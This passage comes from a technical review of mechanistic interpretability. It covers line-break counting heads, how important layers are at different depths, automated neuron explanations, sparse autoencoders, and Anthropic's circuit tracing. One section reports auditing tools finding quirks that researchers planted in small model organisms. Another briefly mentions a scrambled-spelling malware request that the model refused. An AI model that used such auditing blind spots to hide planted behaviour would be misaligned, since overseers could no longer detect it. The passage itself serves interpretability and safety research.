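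They then tested a prediction on text unlike their test passages. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record changes to computer code, so the researchers inserted it into the ordinary passage about aluminum without changing the line's length. As expected, the heads attended partly to the marker instead of only to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

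The explanation doesn't yet cover how the model combines earlier lines of different lengths into one limit, how it handles uncertainty, or how it deals with a next word that spans several tokens. The researchers also chose a task that the model performs very well and that they could vary precisely. They suggest that such tasks are more likely to have clear mechanisms, so we can't infer from this success how often similar work on other tasks would succeed.

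It is also unclear whether the explanation extends to other models. Sinii and Balagansky's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in Llama 3.1-8B, Gemma 2-9B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-410m. They found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks. They also compared features for position in the line with their automatically generated descriptions and identified ways such descriptions fail. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study in open models and disagrees with some of the original result.

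Better tools are probably only part of the reason researchers made more progress on counting than on athlete lookup. Anthropic's researchers first studied counting with classifiers and patching alone, which went badly. They made progress only after a newer tool, an attribution graph that maps how features influence one another, showed them which quantities to look for. But counting also follows a rule that works for every line, so there were meaningful intermediate quantities to find. In addition, most of the counting happens in attention heads, whose weights the researchers could interpret in terms of the count, whereas athlete lookup happens in MLPs. Two cases that differ in so many ways are too few to show which difference mattered most.

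### How far into the network the input matters

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that the positions of the input tokens stay important well beyond the first few layers, although the name "detokenization" suggests that the model has finished with the input by then and is working on something more abstract. They ran arithmetic problems through Llama 3.1-8B and replaced the residual stream at one token, in one layer, with an uninformative average. For a basic arithmetic question, doing this at any token changed the answer in layers up to about the middle of the network, but had little effect in later layers.

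The experiment shows that the model keeps using information from those positions through the first half of the network. It doesn't show that the model still needs the original tokens at that depth, because by the middle layers the residual stream at a token also contains everything earlier layers have added, and the replacement removes all of it. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts.

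Csordás and colleagues skipped whole layers in Llama 3.1-70B and measured the effect on later ones. Layers in the first half strongly influenced later computation, including for later tokens. Layers in the second half mattered for predicting the current token but had little influence on each other or on later tokens. They conclude that the first half gathers and combines information while the second half refines the prediction. They made most of these measurements on ten maths problems, so the results may not apply to other kinds of text.

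They also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. If so, the first layer of a deeper model does a smaller share of the work. That would fit Slapik's conjecture that first layers are simpler in deep language models, although a good match between layers doesn't measure how simple either one is.

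The measurement method affects how important the early layers seem. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on the same exam questions in different ways. When the test compared the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, only the first few layers seemed critical. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance.

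The effect of removing a layer also depended on the task. In Llama 3.1-8B, removing one of the first layers lowered accuracy on a simple retrieval task by up to 80 percentage points, while removing most later layers did almost nothing. On maths problems that Qwen3-8B had to solve in writing, removing certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases. A researcher who used only the retrieval task would conclude that the deep layers hardly matter.

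### How closely this follows the retina's history

Describing early layers as the place where tokens become words is like describing the retina as a filter. Both descriptions are accurate for much of what researchers have measured, but they leave out computations that other inputs reveal. No experiment on split words would have uncovered the character count, just as white noise did not reveal object-motion sensitivity. The R² of 0.985 also closely resembles the good fits of the linear-nonlinear model, since both came from measurements that could not show the more complicated structure underneath.

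The correction came much faster for language models than for the retina. Anthropic's researchers reported the excellent linear fit and the evidence against a single-direction account in the same study. They could compute the model's average state for every count, alter that state directly and read the weights of the attention heads that used it. Retina researchers spent decades on comparable steps for object motion and still rely on indirect evidence for parts of the circuits. Language model researchers also had less reason to be overconfident, because studies of early Pythia units had already shown that features overlap in these layers. Google DeepMind's team stated that it had not explained the athlete lookup.

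Google DeepMind's researchers recommend treating the early lookup as a black box, studying the information it outputs and concentrating on the later circuits that use this information. They expect most of the computation relevant to safety to happen in middle and late layers. This is a sensible use of limited time, even if the lookup isn't simple. But researchers who studied later visual areas also took the retina's output as given, and many were wrong about what it contained. The DeepMind team acknowledges a similar risk, that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that researchers have found everything the early MLPs add to the residual stream.

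## Whether deeper layers are harder to interpret

Google DeepMind's advice to concentrate on later circuits helps only if researchers can interpret later layers. Several groups have measured interpretability at different depths and found no general decline in deeper layers. In image networks, deeper units score slightly better on average. In language models, the trend depends on the measure used, even within the same model.

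These measures count different things as interpretable:

| Measure | What counts as interpretable |
|---|---|
| Image matching | People can use a unit's top-activating images to recognize another image that excites it |
| Explanation scoring | A short description of a unit predicts how strongly it responds to a given text |
| Intervention | Changing the unit changes the model's output in the way the description implies |
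| Substitution | The model still works when a sparse autoencoder's version of a layer replaces the original |
| Auditing | A tool reveals a behaviour that researchers planted in the model |

A unit or layer can do well on any of these without anyone knowing how the network computes its response.

### Testing people on image networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people recruited online could predict the responses of 767 units in nine image networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to vision transformers. They collected more than 130,000 human responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

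In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least. Two new images appeared between these sets, one from each extreme, and the participant chose the one they thought would excite the unit more. With photographs as the reference images, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy varied little between networks. Images that a program generated to excite the unit helped less than photographs did.

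The researchers then averaged the scores within each layer and, in most networks, found no substantial correlation between these averages and depth. The exceptions were a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on 400 million captioned images using the CLIP method. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large data sets may make later layers easier to interpret and early layers harder.

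This is some evidence that the method transfers, since top-activating examples were about as helpful in deep layers as in shallower ones. But the study left out the first convolution layers, because researchers can interpret those more directly by looking at their weights. In GoogLeNet, it sampled only the branched blocks, which begin at the fourth layer, so it skipped three of the five layers that the Circuits team surveyed. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the earliest layers compare with the rest.

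The 80% accuracy also depends on an easy version of the task. The two new images were chosen from about a million photographs because they drew extreme responses from the unit. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with the same reference images but less extreme new ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply at this first step, and with constructed reference images it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

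The responses tapered off smoothly from a single peak, with no separate group at the top. This suggests the harder test was fair, which it would not have been if a unit had one kind of behaviour for its strongest responses and another for the rest. The participants had learned to recognize what excites a unit most, but this knowledge was much less informative about its other responses. The Circuits team saw a similar difference between the strong and weak responses of its curve detector.

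### Seventy million units

Testing every unit this way would be far too expensive, so in 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. For each trial, it calculates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α(D₁ − D₂)).

D₁ is the strongly exciting image's average similarity to the strong reference images minus its average similarity to the weak ones. D₂ is the same difference for the weakly exciting image. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%, and the constant α sets how far a given gap between D₁ and D₂ moves that probability from 50%. Suppose the first image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so D₁ is 0.3. If the second image has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, D₂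 is −0.1. D₁ − D₂ is then 0.4, so the program gives the correct answer a probability above 50%. A unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 trials.

Across units, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allowed. The researchers also tested 236 new participants on the units the program rated easiest and hardest in two networks. The participants did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

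The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. On average, scores started high, fell over the first fifth of the network, rose steadily, and fell again in the last tenth. The rank correlation between depth and score was 0.85 for the most common layer types, which perform the weighted sums, and close to zero for one type of normalization layer, which rescales activity.

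Depth is still a poor predictor of how interpretable a particular unit is. The correlation of 0.85 was calculated from 30 averages, each pooling layers of similar depth from many networks, and these averages differed by only about 12 percentage points. Individual units varied much more, with some close to chance and others almost perfect. The first study sampled about 84 units per network, so it could easily have missed a trend this small.

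Width, rather than depth itself, could explain at least part of the rise, because wider layers also scored higher and later layers in convolutional networks usually have more units. The follow-up also left out each network's first and last layers.

Even so, a forecast based only on the first fifth of these networks would have been wrong for most of their depth. Scores fell over that first fifth, which would have suggested that deeper units would be even harder to interpret.

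GoogLeNet had the highest average score of all 835 networks. The Circuits team did its detailed work on early layers in this network, so the same methods may work less well on the early layers of others. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores.

Newer models may be harder to interpret for reasons unrelated to depth. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested whether people could predict where in a new image a sparse autoencoder feature would respond, or describe what the feature represented. The features came from six vision transformers. Those from four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were consistently less interpretable than those from classifiers of similar size trained on labelled images. All 835 networks in the earlier study had at least some training on ImageNet classification, so that study's depth trend may not hold for general-purpose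 models.

### Automatic explanations of language model neurons

The first large survey of a language model gave a different result. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

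1. GPT-4 reads text that strongly activates a neuron and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only that description and predicts the neuron's activity on other text.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance.

Most scores were low, and they were lower in deeper layers. Even in layer 10, fairly near the input, the average was 0.147. Scores were also lower in larger models, and OpenAI suggested this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

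Part of the decline could come from the explainer. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and better explainers raised the scores. The method also allows only a short description, which suits a neuron that responds to one particular word but may not suit one whose response depends on a whole paragraph. The result shows that a 2023 tool transferred poorly to later layers, and the decline might be smaller with a better explainer.

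Scores also depended on the choice of unit. The researchers searched layer 10 for directions that GPT-4 could explain well and found some with an average score of 0.718. A layer can therefore contain interpretable directions even when its individual neurons score badly. Because the search selected for high scores, the result doesn't show that most of the layer is easy to explain.

Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar decline in BERT, an older language model. The researchers explained features made up of many neurons, and the scores still worsened in later layers, so studying features instead of neurons is not enough to remove the trend.

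### High scores with little causal force

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed that even the best explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons were unreliable. They took 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, from the top 0.6% of the survey. For each neuron, they collected sentences that fitted its explanation and sentences that activated it.

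The neurons responded to 64% of the examples that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them matched those descriptions. One neuron supposedly responded to reflexive pronouns, but it responded to "themselves" in one sentence and not to "herself" in another.

The original scoring could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongly activating passages all contain "2000", so only a random passage containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

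1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The description would therefore nearly always get an excellent score even though half of it is wrong. Testing the retina with white noise had the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as their descriptions suggest. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such swaps for numbers, verbs, times and places.

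Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for those related to numbers, which had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant words had much more effect. The explanations were therefore poor at identifying the neurons that mattered, even where such neurons existed.

In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that followed the relevant words most closely accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. In middle and later layers, however, the researchers saw effects only when they changed neurons in several consecutive layers at once. This makes it harder to trace a computation to a few neurons in a deep layer, but it may only mean that several layers carry the same information. If so, changing one layer would have little effect even if the descriptions of its neurons were correct.

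### Sparse autoencoders at different depths

Since 2023, many researchers have moved from single neurons to sparse autoencoder features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automatic explanation to features from several models and layers. But researchers still disagree about how to judge an autoencoder. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, noted that there was no consensus on a reliable measure. Its main one was

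loss increase = L(with autoencoder) − L(original),

where L is the model's error in predicting the next token. A small increase means that the autoencoder kept most of what later layers need.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared layers of GPT-2 small on several measures. *CE-Bench* (2025) evaluated autoencoders at six layers of Gemma 2 2B, from 0 to 25, by comparing how their features respond to contrasting texts.

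| Model | Measure | Better layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | How well simple text patterns predict a feature's activity | Earlier |
| GPT-2 small | How well features match properties the model probably tracks | Later |
| GPT-2 small | Loss increase after substitution | Earlier |
| Gemma 2 2B | Response to contrasting texts | Middle (10 and 15) |

The conflicting results for GPT-2 small come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement. A measure based on simple text patterns suits early layers, where activity stays closer to the current words. A measure based on broader properties, such as the topic of a passage, would favour later layers, because the network has had more steps to compute those properties.

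The loss increase grew with every layer of GPT-2 small, even though the error in reconstructing the activity dropped near the end of the network. A small error can still raise the loss if it affects something the model's predictions depend on. The Gemma autoencoders increased the loss more on the residual stream, where they replace everything that earlier layers pass on, than on an MLP, where they replace only that layer's contribution.

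*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one group of autoencoders was markedly worse at preserving the model's performance in layers 2 to 4, near the input, and then gradually improved from layer 5 to layer 27.

These results suggest that the method partly transfers from early layers to deeper ones. Researchers can train autoencoders at any depth and find some readable features, but how well this works doesn't steadily rise or fall with depth. A forecast based on one measure in the early layers could be wrong for another measure in the same model.

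### Finding planted behaviours

A more practical test is whether tools can find a behaviour that was not specified in advance. Researchers often run such tests on model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular quirk. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless quirks into small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in several ways, adjusting the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

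They compared the tools at layer 7, in the middle of a 16-layer model, and at one or both of the last two layers, 14 and 15. All the tools in this comparison worked mainly from the difference between the trained model's activity and the original's.

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It worked well at both layers 7 and 14. The two layers often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.
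- The logit lens translates internal activity into the words it would favour if it were the model's final layer. It found almost nothing at layer 7 and usually did much better near the end.
- Steering adds the difference in activity back into the model while it writes about unrelated topics, which may exaggerate the quirk. It worked better at the middle layer for Italian food and at the later layers for submarines.

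The results could change abruptly between neighbouring layers. In one of the submarine models, the logit lens gave words related to the quirk a combined probability of 0.04% at layer 7, 0.3% at layer 14 and 69% at layer 15. The lens treats every layer as if it were the last, so a poor result at a middle layer may mean that the lens decoded that layer badly. A newer version, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes in how layers represent information and works better in early layers.

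The best layer therefore depended on both the tool and the quirk. This makes it hard to transfer a method even between layers in the second half of a network, because someone auditing a model for an unknown behaviour can't choose a layer to suit it. The study tested no early layers, so it can't show how they compare. It also tried sparse autoencoders at only one depth, in a different model. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve models gave a result above the noise.

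Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average in directly trained models, but 16% of the time in models that learned it from another model's outputs. So the layers that work best for planted behaviours may not work best for those that arise in ordinary training. The models were also small, with about a billion parameters, and the quirks were much simpler than deception.

### Labelling a unit and explaining its computation

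If people could label every deep unit correctly, they would know what each one responds to but might still not know how the network produces that response. An image classifier's output unit for "golden retriever" is an extreme case. Its label is certain because people chose it when they built the data set, and its top-activating images should mostly show golden retrievers. But explaining how the network computes that unit's activation from pixels requires explaining the computation in all the earlier layers.

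In the first layer, a filter with an irregular mix of colours and stripes may have no good name, but researchers can read its computation from its weights. Labelling can therefore become easier with depth while explaining the computation becomes harder. Zimmermann and colleagues left the first layers out of both their studies, so their results can't show this contrast.

A participant can score well in the matching task while mislabelling the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the top images for a unit that detects feathers would probably show birds. Someone who thought the unit detected beaks or blue sky could still get every trial right by matching birds with birds. Similarly, a unit labelled "dog" might respond mainly to fur, in which case the label could lead to a wrong prediction about its response to a bear.

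A good score also doesn't show that a unit is useful to the network. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored a network before training, when its weights were still random. Its average score was already above chance because many units responded strongly to colour. The score rose sharply in the first round of training, mostly in later layers, and then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

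In language models, a label can also leave out what a neuron's activity is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or help count sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that "numerical values" could describe both a first-layer neuron that detects a number and a middle-layer neuron that helps compare two numbers. Anyone who compared only the labels would conclude that the two layers do the same thing.

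These studies therefore bear mainly on transfer of method, and mostly on methods for labelling units or detecting behaviours. They don't test transfer of pattern, because none of them compares the wiring of early and deep circuits. They suggest that naming a deep image unit may be no harder than naming a shallower one, but they don't measure how long it takes to explain what either unit computes. Researchers could name the curve detectors at a glance but needed months to explain them. To find out whether that gap grows with depth, researchers would have to choose units at random from different layers and record how long it takes to explain each one well enough to rebuild it.

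## Whether explanations of separate parts add up

Even if researchers could explain every unit in a network, they would still have to combine those explanations to predict what the network does. Using early layers as a base for explaining later ones also depends on combining explanations. If a researcher explains layer 2 in terms of layer 1, and layer 3 in terms of layer 2, every mistake about the first two layers carries over to the explanation of layer 3.

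### How errors accumulate

Suppose a computation has 20 stages and the description of each stage is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the whole chain is right with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Over five stages, roughly the length of the chain the Circuits team rebuilt by hand, the figure is 77%. For it to reach 90% over 20 stages, each description would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

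In a real network, most errors are a matter of degree, and later stages can shrink or enlarge them. Suppose the signal has a size of 1, each description adds an error of 0.05, and every later stage multiplies the errors it receives by g. If all the errors point the same way, their total after 20 stages is

0.05 × (1 + g + g² + … + g¹⁹).

This is 0.25 if g is 0.8, 1.0 if g is 1, and 9.3 if g is 1.2. If g is 1 but the errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22.

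Some features of real networks shrink errors. Rectification removes any error that stays below a unit's threshold. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the residual stream in many language models grows from layer to layer, so new information outweighs old information unless later layers amplify the old. Old errors should fade in the same way.

Errors can also grow when descriptions are chained together. A small mistake can push a unit over its threshold and set off a response that the real network never produces. Researchers fit each description to inputs from the real network, but in a chain it receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier descriptions. The errors are not independent, either. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the activity that sparse autoencoders miss is partly predictable, and large errors recur in the same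 contexts, so the autoencoders leave things out systematically.

The number of stages is also uncertain, because the residual stream lets a signal skip layers. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's top next-token predictions. The 36% figure is therefore only an illustration, and researchers have to measure how errors behave in actual networks.

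### Circuit tracing, step by step

Anthropic's circuit tracing is one of the most developed attempts to join explanations of a language model's parts. Ameisen and colleagues built the method on an 18-layer research model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it uses its features to imitate what an MLP layer computes.
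2. They build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for that of every MLP. The attention layers stay as they are.
3. For one particular prompt, they add an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the imitation. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The result is a local replacement model.
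4. They draw an attribution graph of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another.
5. They remove the nodes and edges that matter least for the output and group related features by hand.
6. They change the same features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

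In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of layer l's output is

ŷ_l = W_1→l a_1 + W_2→l a_2 + … + W_l→l a_l,

where a_k lists the feature activations at layer k and W_k→l contains the weights with which those features contribute to layer l. One feature can therefore stand for a computation that the original model spreads over many layers.

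An edge in the graph is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target. With attention frozen, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total input before the threshold. For example, if a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error term, its total input is 6, and one sixth of it is unexplained.

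The local model's output matches the original model's exactly when the error terms are included. The error terms contain whatever the features failed to capture, so this match is not evidence for the explanation. The match also holds only on the given input, because each input has its own error terms (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

Researchers also train the features for all layers together and then trace backward from one output, rather than working upward from the early layers. Even complete success would show that explanations at different depths can fit together, but not that early explanations make later ones easier to find.

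### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or memorized a direct link between the two cities.

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital, and these also promoted "Austin". A weaker connection ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

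The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely intact. They also ran a similar prompt about Oakland to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

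The swap is good evidence for a real intermediate step, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. But it is less precise than it looks. In the suppression tests, the researchers pushed features to negative values instead of setting them to zero. Ameisen and colleagues explain that this is often necessary, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

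Some of the confirmations are also nearly guaranteed. If the graph contains a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A in the original model will almost certainly lower B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. Testing whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output is more informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answers as the most important check.

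### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample of what they studied.

The replacement model without error terms is a stricter test, because a mistake anywhere can spoil the result. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. In an outside replication, the interpretability company Goodfire reached 59% with its own transcoder.

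Even this test is lenient, because a full test of composition would replace units with their descriptions. The replacement model runs on the features' exact numerical values, and nobody has substituted labels such as "Texas" for them. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are usually much too coarse to account for a feature's precise activity. They made mistakes even with two-digit addition, where they could check a feature on every possible problem. Using only text examples, they at first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

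Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. In an example based on a sentence from a patent document, features supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the two figures were 78% and 37%.

The length of the paths probably explains much of this difference. In another example, paths from the prompt to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If a share of the signal is lost at every step, then

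0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40,

which is close to the measured 61% and 37%. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the agreement may be partly luck. It does suggest that unexplained influence compounds much as in the simple calculation, over a few steps instead of 20.

Shortening the paths can make an explanation less accurate. Given the start of an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in layer 1. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read, but it can hide a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthen each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism even though it gives the right answer.

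Ameisen and colleagues also measured accumulated error directly. They made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects at later layers. After one layer, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the effects drifted gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger sets of features. The graphs did better over short distances. When the researchers ablated features one at a time, the predicted and actual effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72.

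The method failed completely on several kinds of prompt. In one, a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. Other explanations depend on features being inactive. For example, the model has features for being unable to answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. A graph of active features omits them unless a researcher already suspects they matter.

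### What later methods improved

The original graphs were built with the attention patterns held fixed, so they could show that information moved between two tokens but not why. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends on the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph for this prompt showed only that the model had copied the name from earlier in the text.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled much of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head's score for a pair of tokens depends on how well the signals at the two positions match. The researchers wrote each signal as a sum of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs of features. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers hid the feature for an aunt's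 or uncle's name from these heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

They rejected two other designs, one with a readable replacement for the attention layers, because errors built up across layers until they dominated the graphs. The design they kept starts again from the real residual stream at every layer, which keeps errors small. But its connections through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for one prompt.

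They also found that parts of the model compensate for one another. To change the answer in the Aunt Sally example, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of the attention heads. When they froze the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending to the name. An accurate description of one head may therefore not predict what happens when a researcher removes it.

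*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 easier to trace by reducing the number of attention connections it uses. Graphs of the resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer connections between token positions than graphs of the ordinary model to account for 90% of the traced effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to automate the grouping of features that Anthropic's researchers did by hand.

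Replacing a whole model is still hardest in the middle layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. A transcoder with the same number of active features in every layer missed about 5% to 12% of the variation in the first few layers' output, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer. Judging the method by its results on the early layers would therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy in the middle ones.

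Zhuo and colleagues then let the model distribute a fixed total of active features across its layers during training. This reduced the missing share in layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and made the circuits more complete, but the average over all layers fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a chess model where researchers also replaced the attention layers. Every replacement explained more than 60% of the variation in its layer, but the attention replacements did worse in the middle layers.

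Imitating each layer more accurately does not guarantee a better imitation of the whole model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with simplified MLPs made from a model's own neurons. The transcoders ranked in the middle at reproducing each layer's output. But when the researchers ran the model with each complete set of replacements, the transcoder version's predictions differed more from the original model's than any neuron version's did.

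Training can reduce the problem. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used transcoders to represent the difference between a base model and a version trained for reasoning. Replacing some layers always caused less error than replacing all of them, which suggests that later layers were not masking errors from earlier ones. When the training left out a part meant to keep real and replaced layers compatible, each replaced layer still looked accurate, but mixtures of real and replaced layers performed much worse. The task was easier than replacing a whole model, because the base model already agreed with the reasoning model on about 61% of tokens.

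*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explicitly aims for explanations that can be combined. Its method splits a model's weights into many simple pieces, of which only a few should matter for any one input. Suppose one prompt needs pieces 1 and 2, and another needs pieces 2 and 3. An explanation that covers both prompts has to include all three pieces, so the model must still work on the first prompt whether piece 3 is present, absent or partly present. Training therefore searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, fully or partly, and adjusts the pieces until that removal does little harm.

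They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found pieces they could interpret, including some that spread over several attention heads, and used what they learned to edit by hand how the model handles emotion. This comes closer than most work on language models to the hand-built curve detectors. But four layers are too few to test whether such explanations still add up over a long chain of layers.

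### Circuits on changed prompts

An explanation of one prompt is little use to build on if it fails on the next one. The best-known test case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something. For example, given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model correctly adds "Mary". The researchers who found this circuit in 2023 described a three-step procedure in which the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains.

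Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added the words "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so the procedure should leave no answer. In another version, Mary appears three times. The table shows the log probability of "Mary" minus that of "John", so a higher number means a stronger preference for the right name.

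| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

With three mentions, "Mary" was about 3.4 times as probable as "John" in the full model and about 24 times as probable in the circuit. A researcher who checked only whether the circuit still got the answer right would have concluded that the explanation passed.

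Nainani and colleagues traced this success to how researchers test circuits, which is by replacing every signal outside the circuit with an average. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition needed input only from the second "John". On the changed sentences, an important head in the full model divided its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, the test had removed the other names' paths to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit always suppressed "John". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label for the second mention of the subject.

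They then searched for new circuits on the changed sentences. The new circuits contained every component of the original, and 92% and 85% of the connections overlapped. The list of parts generalized well, but the three-step account of what the parts do together did not.

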